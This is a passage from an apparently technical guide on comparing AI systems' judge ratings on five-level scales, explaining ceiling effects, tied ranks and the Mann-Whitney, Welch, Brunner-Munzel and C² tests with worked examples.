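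The numbering matters so much because the control group has more people at both ends of the scale. Lowering the number for the bottom level therefore lowers the control group's mean more than the other group's, and raising the number for the top level raises it more. With "symptom-free" as 5 instead of 4 and "no improvement" back at 1, the control group leads by the same 0.05 points. However, the difference after recoding is only about 0.04 standard deviations, and it was significant only because there were 20,000 patients. With 100 patients per group, neither numbering would produce a significant result.

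In the running example, renumbering the levels can change the size of A's lead in mean rating but not its direction. A's outputs reach every level above 1 more often than B's: 80% to 55% for a 5, 95% to 80% for at least a 4, 99% to 92% for at least a 3, and 100% to 98% for at least a 2. This pattern is called stochastic dominance, and it guarantees the dominant system a higher mean under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. With the numerals 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, for instance, A's mean is 35.5 and B's is 27.5.

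Schnuerch and colleagues argue that researchers should check for dominance before they compare any summary of two sets of ratings. In one of their invented examples, 100 Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad. The students have the higher average, but more Marines than students choose each extreme: 40 Marines and 5 students answer "never", and 30 Marines and 20 students answer "always". Reporting only that students are sadder would miss this pattern. They think a rank test doesn't help, because it also reduces the comparison to which group tends to give higher ratings.

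If one system dominates another, its mean is higher whatever increasing numerals are assigned to the ratings, but unequal spread can still make the comparison misleading. The consistent system above dominates the erratic one, although their average quality is identical, because the outputs on which the erratic system excels all lie above the highest cut point. The improved erratic system has more fives than the consistent one but fewer outputs rated at least 4, so neither dominates and the order of their means depends on the numerals. The improved erratic system would have the higher mean if the step from 4 to 5 counted nearly nine times as much as each of the others.

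### Before-and-after comparisons

To find out whether a change helps one system more than another, evaluators may measure each system before and after the change and subtract one gain from the other (difference-in-differences). A nonzero result is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the change depends on the system. The ceiling can produce an interaction on its own when one system starts closer to the top of the scale.

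Suppose a better prompt improves the outputs of two systems by exactly one unit of latent quality, raising the weaker system's latent mean from 3 to 4 and the stronger's from 5 to 6. By the first table in this section, the weaker system's mean rating rises by 0.93 and the stronger's by 0.31, so the prompt seems to help the weaker system three times as much. The share of fives, however, rises by 24 percentage points for both. As a share of the outputs rated below 5 before the change, that rise is 26% for the weaker system and 78% for the stronger, so on this measure the prompt seems to help the stronger system three times as much.

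Cut points can create interactions in the middle of the scale too. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, study whether language models treat people with two identities differently from what each identity alone would predict. In their example, a hidden score starts at 2.2, the cut point between the answers 2 and 3 is 2.5, and two identities each add 0.2 to the score. Either identity alone brings the score to 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together bring it to 2.6, which rounds to 3. The identities appear to interact on the answer scale, although their effects on the hidden score are additive.

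Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets without any interaction and rounded the scores to questionnaire answers. Rounding produced some departure from simple addition in 660 to 724 of the 738 combinations they tested. Most of these departures were tiny, and on average only 3.35 per dataset were large enough that their test would probably detect them. The test was meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of datasets, but it raised them in 40%, or in 20% if detections of those larger departures don't count as false. On unrounded scores, it flagged an average of only 0.09 combinations per dataset.

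A judge that avoids one end of the scale has a similar effect. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that measures how far language models reinforce one-sided emotional attachment in users, subtracts the scores of control conversations from those of treatment conversations. Two judges scored the responses, and Judge B rarely gave a 0. The average control score was 0.289 with Judge A and 1.207 with Judge B, so Judge B's scores left much less room for a difference between control and treatment. For the Claude models, whose control scores had been lowest, the effects calculated from Judge B's scores were negative on all three dimensions.

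*CoMPASS* attributes this pattern to a floor effect. A floor explains the weaker effects well but the negative ones less easily, because raising low scores to a common minimum usually shrinks a difference without reversing it. Judge B may also have applied the rubric differently to the two kinds of conversation. The order of the models under test was almost the same with both judges (a rank correlation of 0.98), so *CoMPASS* relies on the order and treats the effect sizes as specific to Judge A.

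Ratings near a ceiling can shift for reasons other than the ceiling. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), on how earlier scores influence a judge, found that ratings fell compared with a baseline condition. The ceiling may have contributed, since ratings that start near 5 have more room to fall than to rise. Across 160 combinations of model and task, the falls were larger where the baseline was close to 5. But away from the ceiling, ratings still fell by an average of 0.227 points (95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.343), so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

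Another check is to repeat the calculation on several scales. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on an easy benchmark tier but only from 57% to 66% on real data. The benchmark gain was larger on all three scales tested, which were percentage points, log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) and the share of remaining errors removed. The size of the difference did depend on the scale, as the share of the benchmark gain that failed to carry over was 78.5% in points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% in errors removed.

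Hole and Ratcliffe (2025), in *Difference‐in‐differences with ordinal data*, propose expressing the effect on ordinal ratings as a change in the probability of each answer. This avoids assigning numbers to the levels and shows where on the scale the change occurred. An interaction is more convincing when one system's ratings go up and the other's go down, because a ceiling can hide an improvement but can't make it look like a decline as long as the system's spread stays the same.

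### When the mean is the right target

All these objections apply when the evaluator wants to measure something behind the ratings. Sometimes each rating has an agreed value, and the average of those values is what the evaluator needs. Suppose that a company's staff correct every output before it goes to a customer. An output rated 5 needs no correction, a 4 takes two minutes, a 3 takes ten, a 2 takes thirty and a 1 takes an hour. The evaluator can then average the minutes instead of the numerals 1 to 5. In the running example, A's outputs need an average of 1.0 minutes of work and B's need 4.7.

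The ceiling does no harm in this case either. Once an output needs no correction, any further quality makes no difference to the company, so the ceiling hides no information that it could use. The consistent system needs about one minute of correction per output, and the improved erratic system needs more than three, despite its higher latent mean. The company would therefore be right to choose the consistent system. The reversal in the mean ratings, which looked like an error, ranks the two systems correctly by correction time.

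Welch's t-test is a sound way to compare such means. Karch, who recommends a rank-based test for most ordinal data, notes that in large samples Welch's test typically has the correct false-positive rate and high power even when the data aren't normal. On the running example's 1 to 5 ratings, it gives t = 4.18 with 157 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.00005. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 0.26 to 0.72 points.

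The sample size needed depends on how many outputs fall below the top rating. A has 20 such outputs, enough for a usable estimate of its mean and standard deviation. If it had only three, both estimates would depend almost entirely on how low those three ratings happened to be. If all 100 ratings were fives, the standard deviation would be 0 and Welch's test would treat A's mean as known exactly. Yet a system that scores below 5 on 3% of prompts has about a 5% chance of receiving 100 fives in a row.

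## How the Mann-Whitney test handles tied ratings

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the ratings, so unlike Welch's test, it doesn't depend on the numbers the evaluator assigns to the levels. This is an advantage when those numbers have no agreed meaning. But on a five-level scale with a ceiling, many outputs have the same rating, and these ties affect both the calculation and what the result means.

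### Ranks, wins and ties

The evaluator first pools the 200 ratings of the running example, sorts them from lowest to highest and numbers the places from 1 to 200. Outputs with the same rating get the same rank, which is the average of the places they occupy. For instance, the 135 fives occupy places 66 to 200, so each gets rank 133.

| Rating | System A | System B | Both | Places | Average rank |
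|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1–2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3–9 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 10–25 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 26–65 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 55 | 135 | 66–200 | 133 |

A's ranks add up to 11,398.5. The lowest total that 100 outputs could have is 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050. The test statistic, U, is the difference between the two, 6,348.5.

Comparing each of A's 100 outputs with each of B's 100, and giving A one point for a win and half a point for a tie, produces the same number. There are 10,000 pairs. A's 80 fives each beat the 45 B outputs rated 4 or lower, for 3,600 wins. Its 15 fours each beat 20 outputs, its 4 threes each beat 8, and its single 2 beats B's two ones, so A has 3,934 wins in all. The systems tie in 4,829 pairs, 4,400 of which are a 5 against a 5, and B wins the other 1,237. A's total is therefore 3,934 + 2,414.5 = 6,348.5 points.

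Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the probability of superiority, p = 0.635. A wins 39.3% of the pairs, loses 12.4% and ties 48.3%. These three shares are worth reporting with p, because a system that won 63.5% of the pairs and lost the rest would have the same p.

### From U to a p-value

If both systems had the same distribution of ratings, it would make no difference which outputs carried the label A. A permutation test shuffles the labels many times and recalculates U after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which U is at least as far from 5,000, its expected value, as the observed 6,348.5. With 100 outputs per system there are more than 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to assign the labels, as Karch points out, so software either samples them at random or uses a normal approximation.

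The approximation divides the distance from the expected value by the standard deviation of U, which gives a z-score. With n₁ and n₂ outputs and N = n₁ + n₂, the variance is

variance of U = (n₁n₂ / 12) × [(N + 1) − Σ(t³ − t) / (N(N − 1))]

where t is the number of ratings at a level and the sum runs over all levels. Without ties, every t is 1 and the sum is 0. In the running example, the ties reduce the term in square brackets from 201 to 137.5, and the fives alone account for almost all of the reduction. The standard deviation of U is 338, and z = 1,348.5 / 338 = 3.98, for a p-value of about 0.00007.

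The variance falls because exchanging the labels of two outputs with the same rating doesn't change U. A program that ignores the ties overestimates how much U varies by chance, so its p-values are too large. In the running example, it would use a standard deviation of 409 and report a z of 3.29 and a p-value of 0.001. The difference would still be significant. But with this many ties, the false-positive rate for two equal systems would be about 1.8% instead of 5%, and the test would miss more real differences.

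With a more severe ceiling, the error can make the test useless. Suppose 190 of the 200 ratings are fives and the other ten, all from B, are fours. All ten would fall in the same group by chance only about 0.15% of the time. The corrected z is 3.24, but the uncorrected z is only 1.22. No other split of these ratings is more lopsided, so the uncorrected test could never detect a difference.

*Assumptions and testing* (2015), a blog post, describes a 1999 comparison in which 11 statistics packages sometimes disagreed on the result of the Mann-Whitney test, mainly because of ties. In the example data, from rats balancing on a rotating cylinder, 19 of the 24 values were identical. According to the post, even a rank-based test isn't very attractive for such data. Packages now routinely correct for ties, which an evaluator can check by entering the counts above.

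### How ranks weight the levels

U depends only on which rating in each pair is higher, so renumbering the levels without changing their order doesn't change U. In Karch's therapy trial, changing the number assigned to one level made a t-test significant, but the Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value above .999 with both numberings.

Converting ratings to ranks still sets distances between the levels, and these are larger between common ratings than between rare ones. In the table above, the step from 4 to 5 is 87.5 ranks, while the step from 1 to 2 is only 4.5. On ratings with a ceiling, the test therefore comes close to comparing the shares of fives. Recording only whether each output got a 5 would change p from 0.635 to 0.625, and changing B's two ones to twos would change it by 0.0001. That weighting is hard to defend in an audit of crisis responses, where a 1 means a harmful answer.

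*Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, another blog post, makes this criticism in general terms. When one group has both more high values and more low ones, comparing the groups requires a trade-off between them, and a rank test sets the weights by how common the values are. The post argues that ordinal analyses do not make weaker assumptions than comparisons of means. An analyst who won't assign weights to the levels has to assume either that there are no trade-offs or that it doesn't matter how the test makes them.

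The post also notes that comparisons of this kind may not produce a consistent order. Suppose system C gets a 3 on every output, D gets a 2 on 60% and a 5 on 40%, and E gets a 4 on 60% and a 1 on 40%. C beats D in 60% of pairs, D beats E in 64%, and E beats C in 60%, so ranking the systems by pairwise Mann-Whitney tests would identify no best system. Ranking them by mean rating can't produce such a cycle, although the order depends on the numbers assigned to the rating levels.

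There is no trade-off when one system dominates the other, as A dominates B, but p doesn't show whether one does. In Schnuerch and colleagues' invented survey of sadness, neither group dominates, yet the students' probability of superiority over the Marines is 0.63, almost the same as A's over B.

### Three hypotheses for one test

Researchers describe the Mann-Whitney test's hypothesis in three ways. According to Karch, each description is legitimate under its own assumptions, and all three require independent observations.

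The first hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal in every respect. Testing it requires no further assumptions, and the false-positive rate is correct. But the test can't detect every kind of difference. In Karch's first therapy example, the two groups differ at all four levels, yet p is exactly 0.5, so even a very large sample would not reliably reveal the difference. A significant result also shows only that the distributions differ, which is less than most evaluators want to claim.

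The second hypothesis is that the medians are equal. The third is that the groups are stochastically equal, meaning that A beats B as often as B beats A. Testing either one requires the strong additional assumption that the two distributions are identical whenever the hypothesis is true. Two systems with p = 0.5 but different spreads violate this assumption, and the test can then have the wrong false-positive rate even in large samples.

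Karch considers stochastic equality the best match for the question of whether one group tends to score higher. Many researchers conclude that one group does without making the assumption this requires. Schlag's *Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing* (2015) surveyed 32 economics papers that used the rank-sum or signed-rank test, and all of them claimed evidence that one method was better without making additional assumptions. Grendar's R package *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (R-universe, 2025) addresses the problem by testing stochastic equality (p = 0.5) directly, for both discrete and continuous data.

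### Why it is not a test of medians

In the running example, both systems have a median of 5 but the p-value is about 0.00007, so the test does not compare medians.

In Karch's second therapy example, 40% of control patients do not improve and 60% improve slightly, while 60% of treated patients improve slightly and 40% become symptom-free. A random treated patient does better than a random control patient 64% of the time and never does worse, so p is 0.82 when each tie counts as half. The therapy clearly works, but a comparison of medians would find no effect because the median is "slight improvement" in both groups.

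Larger samples make the mismatch worse. Karch simulated two continuous distributions with the same median but different shapes, for which p is about 0.56. As the samples grew, the share of significant results rose towards 100%. These would be false positives for a researcher testing medians, but correct detections for one testing stochastic equality.

Statisticians have tried for years to correct the misconception that the Mann-Whitney test is a test of medians. Hart (2001), in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, warned medical researchers that differences in spread can matter too. Divine, Norton and colleagues (2018), in *The wilcoxon-mann-whitney procedure fails as a test of medians*, give real and constructed counterexamples. They conclude that the test assesses the probability of superiority, and recommend basing the reported summary on that instead of on medians.

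The Mann-Whitney test can be interpreted as a comparison of medians if one distribution is a copy of the other shifted up or down. Ratings with a ceiling can't meet this condition, because fives can't increase when the rest of the distribution shifts up.

### Whether Likert-style items need a rank test

Methodologists disagree about whether ordinal ratings require rank-based methods. The journal *Medical Education* published four short papers on this between 2004 and 2008, and University of Virginia Library's *Nonparametric and Parametric Power* finds no convincing consensus in them. Jamieson (2004) argued that such ratings are ordinal, and that even if the steps between them are equal, the ratings are often skewed or polarized. Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, objected that rank-based methods are less sensitive and less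 powerful, though they mainly defended using means for scores that average several items. Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, also defended t-tests for Likert data.

Part of the disagreement is about whether measurement theory can rule out particular statistics. The psychologist S. S. Stevens listed the statistics that each type of scale permits, and did not include means for ordinal scales. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) replies that tests rarely make assumptions about the type of scale, and that researchers would do better to examine the statistical assumptions they do make. This is a fair point about false-positive rates, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether a difference in means would hold if the levels were numbered differently.

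Simulations can settle the claims about errors and power. In *Five-Point Likert Items*, de Winter and Dodou (2010) defined 14 distributions of answers, ranging from near-unanimous agreement to an even split between the extremes. For each pair of distributions, they drew 10,000 pairs of samples, with equal groups of 10, 30 or 200 and two combinations of unequal groups. They ran Student's t-test on the ratings and again on the ranks, and treated the test on ranks as equivalent to the Mann-Whitney test.

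When both samples came from the same distribution, the false-positive rates of both tests were usually close to 5% and never above 8%. They were below 1% for a distribution with 90% fives and groups of 10, because such samples rarely contain enough lower ratings to give a significant result, however those ratings are divided between the groups. Identical distributions have equal spreads, so these results don't cover systems that are stochastically equal but differ in spread. De Winter and Dodou's advice to prefer Student's t-test to Welch's is therefore weakly supported when spreads may differ.

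The tests had similar power for most pairs of distributions and differed by more than 10 percentage points for only a few. The table shows some of these exceptions. The differences in means and the values of p can be calculated from the distributions. A miss is a comparison in which the test found no significant difference.

| Shares at levels 1 to 5 (%) | Compared with (%) | Ratings per group | Difference in means | p | Missed by t-test (%) | Missed by rank test (%) |
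|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 6, 90 | 1, 3, 6, 30, 60 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 35 | 22 |
| 70, 20, 6, 3, 1 | 80, 12, 4, 3, 1 | 200 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 67 | 41 |
| 15, 5, 15, 25, 40 | 1, 4, 50, 30, 15 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 71 | 9 |
| 1, 3, 6, 30, 60 | 45, 5, 0, 5, 45 | 30 | 1.45 | 0.67 | 4 | 30 |
| 5, 10, 20, 45, 20 | 45, 5, 0, 5, 45 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1 | 55 |

The spacing of the ranks explains the pattern. In the first row, the groups differ mostly in their proportions of fours and fives, and ranking widens the gap between those two ratings near a ceiling. The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale in the second row. In the last two rows, 45% of one group's ratings are ones, which lower its mean a lot but have less effect on its ranks. A system that usually does well but fails completely on many prompts would have ratings like this group's, and a t-test would be more likely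 than the Mann-Whitney test to detect its failures.

The third row shows that "power" can be misleading here. The first group has more fives and also more ones, and these differences nearly cancel out in the means but not in p. De Winter and Dodou count a test as successful if it detects any difference between the distributions, whether or not the means differ. The t-test missed most of these differences because the means differed little.

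The rank test keeps its advantage with skewed ratings in large samples. In the second and third rows, it was clearly ahead of the t-test with 200 ratings per group. Textbooks, however, often recommend rank tests for small samples and t-tests for large ones, and Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, calls it a paradox that medical researchers use more rank tests as their samples grow. The advantage also depends on which group is larger. With 5 ratings from the distribution with 90% fives and 20 from the one with 40%, the rank test detected the difference 23 percentage points more often than the t-test. With the group sizes swapped, the t-test detected it 2 points more often.

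In the running example, Welch's t-test and the Mann-Whitney test give similar p-values, 0.00005 and 0.00007. Cohen's d is 0.59 whether calculated on the ratings or on their ranks. A has more fives, which favors the Mann-Whitney test, but B has more very low ratings, which favors Welch's t-test. When the results differ more than this, reporting only the smaller p-value raises the false-positive rate.

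### Power as the pile-up gets worse

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, simulated two groups of 50 scores with a fixed difference in the underlying parameter. They shifted both groups towards the end of the scale by varying amounts and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. All the tests detected the difference less often as more scores piled up at the end of the scale.

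The tests' relative performance depended on how the scores were generated. With a beta-binomial model, which gave whole-number scores from 0 to 7, the Mann-Whitney test detected the difference up to 25.3 percentage points more often than a t-test on scores transformed to stretch both ends of the scale. It also detected the difference up to 49.9 points more often than a trimmed t-test, which discards the highest and lowest scores. With an ordered logistic model, in which cut points divide a latent quality into levels, the Mann-Whitney test and Welch's test performed about equally well. If a judge works roughly like the ordered logistic model and the systems have similar spreads, switching from Welch's test to the Mann-Whitney test adds little power.

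A Mann-Whitney test and a comparison of means can both miss a real effect, because a severe ceiling weakens both tests. In 2008, Schnall reported that people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference, which Schnall blamed on a ceiling effect because many participants had given the maximum rating. Critics answered that the two tests led to the same conclusion, but this agreement doesn't rule out a ceiling problem.

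Šimkovic and Träuble instead simulated ratings with the original study's effect at different ceiling levels, including those seen in the replication. They concluded that the ceiling was very unlikely to have hidden the effect. Evaluators can check a nonsignificant result the same way. They can simulate ratings with the observed share of fives and the smallest difference that matters to them, then count how often their test detects that difference.

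## Unequal spread and the Brunner-Munzel test

The Mann-Whitney test calculates its p-value as if both systems had the same distribution of ratings. Near a ceiling, systems of different quality rarely have the same distribution, because the better one usually has less spread, as A does in the running example. The Brunner-Munzel test, published in 2000, uses the same probability of superiority, p, but allows the distributions to differ.

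Unequal spread causes false positives only when neither system has an advantage (p = 0.5). Two systems can meet this condition and still differ in spread on a scale with a ceiling. Suppose system F gets 60% fives and 40% fours, while system G gets 68% fives, 12% fours and 20% threes or lower. G has more fives but also more bad outputs, and each system wins 27.2% of the pairs. A test of stochastic equality should therefore report a difference in only 5% of comparisons.

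### How the Mann-Whitney p-value goes wrong

Karch simulated this using two normal distributions with the same mean but variances of 1 and 4. One group was always twice as large as the other, and the smaller group ranged from 10 to 1,000 scores. The Mann-Whitney test reported a difference in about 9% of comparisons, and larger samples didn't lower that rate. Here p is exactly 0.5, unlike in Karch's simulation of equal medians, so these are false positives even if the test is treated as a test of stochastic equality. They occur because the test underestimates how much its estimate of p varies by chance.

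The error comes from the variance that the Mann-Whitney test assumes for the scores' standings. A score's standing is the share of the other group's scores that it exceeds, with ties counted as half. If both groups have the same continuous distribution, standings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, which the test assumes for both groups. In Karch's simulation, many scores from the wider group lie above or below nearly all of the narrower group, so their standings have a variance of 0.148. Scores from the narrower group mostly fall in the middle of the wider group, so their standings have a variance of only 0.032.

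In large samples, the variance of the estimated p is roughly the sum of each group's variance in standings divided by that group's size. The group with the wider spread contributes most of the uncertainty, especially if it is small. The Mann-Whitney test underestimates the uncertainty when the wider group is the smaller one, which gives too many false positives, and overestimates it when the wider group is the larger one, which causes the test to miss real differences.

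In *The Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem in Small Samples*, Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022) found the same pattern on a five-level scale. They simulated 100,000 comparisons for each combination of group sizes, with 15 or 30 ratings per group and p = 0.5. The table compares their results with a large-sample calculation for Karch's two normal distributions.

| Size of the wider group | False positives, normal scores, calculated (%) | False positives, five-level ratings, simulated (%) |
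|---|---|---|
| Half the narrower group | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Equal | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Twice the narrower group | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Karch's article appears to put the variance of 4 in the larger group, which should give a rate of about 3%. The reported 9% fits a variance of 4 in the smaller group, so the description probably swaps the two groups. This doesn't affect Karch's conclusion, but it matters to anyone who wants to know which designs are risky.

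For systems F and G, the same calculation with a correction for ties gives a rate of 5.6% if they have equal numbers of outputs, about 7% if G has half as many as F, and 9% if it has a fifth as many. An evaluator is therefore in the worst position when comparing a few ratings of a new, erratic system with a large archive of ratings for a steady one. Using equal group sizes is an easy precaution, but it isn't always enough. In one of Nowak and colleagues' simulations, with normally distributed scores and one standard deviation five times the other, the rate was 8.1% with 30 scores in each group.

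### The Brunner-Munzel statistic

The Brunner-Munzel test estimates the variance of the standings separately for each group. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) explains the calculation without ranks. It can be laid out as a table with a row for each output of A and a column for each output of B, where each entry is 1 if A's output wins, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 if A's output loses. The average of all entries estimates p. The average of a row is the standing of one output of A, and the average of a column is the share of A's outputs that beat one output of B, counting ties as half.

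Now replace a single output of A with a new one and leave everything else unchanged. Only one row changes, and the variance of the row averages shows how much such a change typically matters. The same reasoning applies to B's columns. Oku treats the effects of all these replacements as additive, which gives

SE² = (variance of A's row averages) / n_A + (variance of B's column averages) / n_B

where SE is the standard error of the estimated p, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of outputs. The test statistic is

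W = (estimated p − 0.5) / SE

In the running example, outputs with the same rating have the same row or column average, so the table of 10,000 entries reduces to a few numbers.

| Rating | Outputs of A | Share of B that each one beats | Outputs of B | Share of A that beats each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 0.725 | 55 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.325 | 25 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.140 | 12 | 0.970 |
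| 2 | 1 | 0.050 | 6 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 2 | 1.000 |

Both sets of shares average 0.635, which is p. Their variances are 0.0345 for A and 0.0694 for B, so B's outputs contribute about two thirds of the uncertainty. The standard error is the square root of (0.0345 + 0.0694) / 100, or 0.0322, and W = (0.635 − 0.5) / 0.0322 = 4.18.

Dividing an estimate by its own estimated standard error is called studentization. In large samples, W follows a standard normal distribution when p = 0.5, even if the two groups differ in spread. For smaller samples, Brunner and Munzel recommended a t-distribution, which has heavier tails and so gives larger p-values. If v_A and v_B are the two terms of SE², its degrees of freedom are

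df = (v_A + v_B)² / (v_A² / (n_A − 1) + v_B² / (n_B − 1))

Welch's t-test uses this formula for means. Karch (2023), in *bmtest*, describes the Mann-Whitney test as essentially Student's t-test on ranks, and the Brunner-Munzel test as the corresponding version of Welch's t-test.

With 178 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.00005. The 95% confidence interval for p is 0.635 ± 1.97 × 0.0322, or 0.57 to 0.70. Welch's t-test on the ratings also gave 4.18, though the match to two decimals is a coincidence. The Mann-Whitney z was 3.98. All three tests show a clear lead for A, so with 100 outputs per system the choice between them makes no practical difference here.

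It would matter more if the groups were unequal in size. With the same shares of ratings but 300 outputs from A and 100 from B, the Mann-Whitney z is 5.25 and the Brunner-Munzel W is 4.74. With 100 from A and 300 from B, z is 4.64 and W is 5.63. The Mann-Whitney test looks more sensitive than the Brunner-Munzel test when the system with the more variable standings has fewer outputs, which is also when the Mann-Whitney test gives too many false positives.

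### Small groups and permutation

With fewer than about ten ratings per group, the t-distribution is a poor approximation. The permutation version shuffles the labels, as for the Mann-Whitney test, but recalculates W instead of U. If the original groups differed in spread, shuffling gives U the wrong spread. W largely avoids this problem because its standard error is recalculated after each shuffle. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), such a studentized permutation test has exactly the right false-positive rate when the distributions are equal, and approximately the right rate in large samples when the distributions differ but p = 0.5.

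On a short scale, the permutation version can reject the null hypothesis too rarely. Nowak and colleagues drew both groups' five-level ratings from the same distribution and found false positives in only 2.4% of comparisons with seven ratings per group and 3.4% with ten. A very small sample with many ties can produce only a few different values of W, so the test's false-positive rate often can't get close to 5%.

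Karch recommends using every possible shuffle when neither group is much larger than 10, and 10,000 random shuffles otherwise, falling back on the t-distribution if that takes too long. Software may not do this automatically. For example, the *brunnermunzel* function in the Python library SciPy uses the t-distribution by default, and its documentation suggests the permuted test for samples smaller than 10.

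### Error rates and power

Karch's 2021 article also compared the two tests under a range of conditions meant to resemble psychological data. The Brunner-Munzel test's false-positive rate never exceeded 6%, and it stayed between 4.90% and 5.16% when the first group had at least 50 scores. The Mann-Whitney test's rate fell outside 4% to 6% in about one in six conditions, and even in the largest samples it varied from 3.2% to 10.2%. On the five-level scale of Nowak and colleagues, a Brunner-Munzel test with slightly reduced degrees of freedom had false-positive rates of 5.1% to 5.3% for the three combinations of group sizes in the first table.

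Karch compared power only where the Mann-Whitney test's assumptions held, because a test with too many false positives would seem more powerful than it is. The average difference in power was 1.4 percentage points. The Brunner-Munzel test had up to 4 points more power with symmetric distributions, but the Mann-Whitney test usually had more power with skewed ones, by up to 10.3 points.

Karch calls this advantage slight and still recommends the Brunner-Munzel test as the default. The exception matters more for judge ratings, because ratings with a ceiling are nearly always skewed. But the Mann-Whitney test clearly outperformed the Brunner-Munzel test only when the group sizes were also unequal, so an evaluator who collects equal numbers of outputs loses little by using the Brunner-Munzel test. Karch also advises against choosing a test after inspecting the ratings, because this distorts the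 chosen test's error rates.

### Weaknesses and proposed repairs

Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025) report in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem with Compatible Confidence Intervals* that the Brunner-Munzel test gives too many false positives in small samples, and that the excess is proportionally larger at strict significance levels such as 0.5%. Evaluators who compare many systems need such levels. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so the simplest correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below 0.05 / 45, or about 0.001.

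The other weakness is that the confidence interval can include impossible values of p. In an example with groups of 10 and 7, the estimated p is 0.80 and the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05. The interval also contains the true value less often than it should when p is above about 0.8.

Nowak and colleagues tried several variance estimates and formulas for the degrees of freedom. The best combination used a variance estimate by Perme and Manevski and calculated the degrees of freedom as if each group had two fewer observations. Its false-positive rate was close to 5% with at least 15 observations per group and somewhat lower with fewer. They admit that subtracting two observations has no sound theoretical justification.

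Schüürhuis and colleagues instead propose the C² test. It replaces the Brunner-Munzel variance, which tends to be slightly too large, with an unbiased estimate and multiplies the squared statistic by a correction factor:

C² = 4p(1 − p) × (p − 0.5)² / (unbiased variance of the estimated p)

where p is the estimate from the sample. The evaluator compares C² with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The factor 4p(1 − p) is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.64 when p is 0.8, which makes the test more cautious about extreme estimates. Nowak and colleagues had found the unbiased variance a poor choice on its own because it gave slightly too many false positives, so the correction factor is an essential part of the repair.

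The C² test's confidence interval always stays between 0 and 1 and agrees with the test's result. In simulations with at least 15 observations per group, the test kept closer to the intended false-positive rate than the Brunner-Munzel test and had almost the same power. The exception was small samples of highly skewed five-level ratings, where the C² test gave slightly too many false positives. Schüürhuis and colleagues suspect that the variance estimate becomes unreliable when most ratings fall in one category. Ceiling-heavy judge ratings have this pattern, so the C² test still needs checking on small sets of them.

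Their clinical example has a strong floor effect. Patients rated their shoulder pain after surgery from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), and 16 of the 22 who had a new suction procedure gave a 1, compared with 4 of the 19 controls. The probability that a treated patient had less pain than a control, with ties counted as half, was 0.84. The Brunner-Munzel interval is 0.70 to 0.97. The formula for the C² interval gives about 0.68 to 0.93, which is lower at both ends. The treatment appears to work by either method.

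The repairs barely change the results in the running example. The square root of C² is 4.03, the statistic with Perme and Manevski's variance is 4.16, and the C² interval for p is again 0.57 to 0.70. Oku expects the Brunner-Munzel and C² tests to replace the Mann-Whitney test eventually, but recommends the Brunner-Munzel test for now because major statistics programs may not include the C² test for a while.

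If A receives only fives, the Brunner-Munzel test has the same problem as Welch's test, because A's outputs all rank the same against B's and so contribute nothing to the standard error. No variance estimate can make up for this missing information.

### When ranks still favor the wrong system

These tests correct the uncertainty around p, but p describes the ratings, not latent quality. The consistent and erratic systems from the section on means both have a latent mean of 4.6, with spreads of 0.5 and 1.5. On the five-level scale, a random output from the consistent system is rated higher than one from the erratic system 37.0% of the time and lower 22.5% of the time. Cliff's delta, the difference between these shares, is 0.14 in favor of the consistent system, and p is 0.57.

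The ceiling causes this difference by turning many of the erratic system's best outputs into ties. Without cut points, each system would beat the other half the time, because both quality distributions are symmetric around 4.6. With 100 outputs per system, the Brunner-Munzel test would report a significant difference in about half of all comparisons. A t-test did so in about nine out of ten, so using ranks helps, but the advantage shrinks as samples grow. The Brunner-Munzel test correctly detects that the ratings are not stochastically equal, but an evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the average quality differs.

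Rank comparisons can also favor the system with the lower latent mean. When the erratic system's latent mean rises to 4.9, its output is rated higher in 25.8% of pairs and the consistent system's in 30.1%, so Cliff's delta still favors the consistent system by 0.04. The erratic system would need a latent mean of just over 5.0 to tie on ranks, compared with about 5.3 to tie on mean ratings. Correcting the comparison further requires an explicit model of latent quality or ratings that distinguish among the best outputs.

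### When the spread is the finding

Sometimes the difference in spread matters most to the evaluator. Systems F and G have p = 0.5, so a correct test of stochastic equality will usually not reject, but a fifth of G's outputs get a 3 or lower and none of F's do. G may be the better choice for drafting advertising slogans, where a person picks the best of several, but its low ratings could rule it out for answering people in a crisis.

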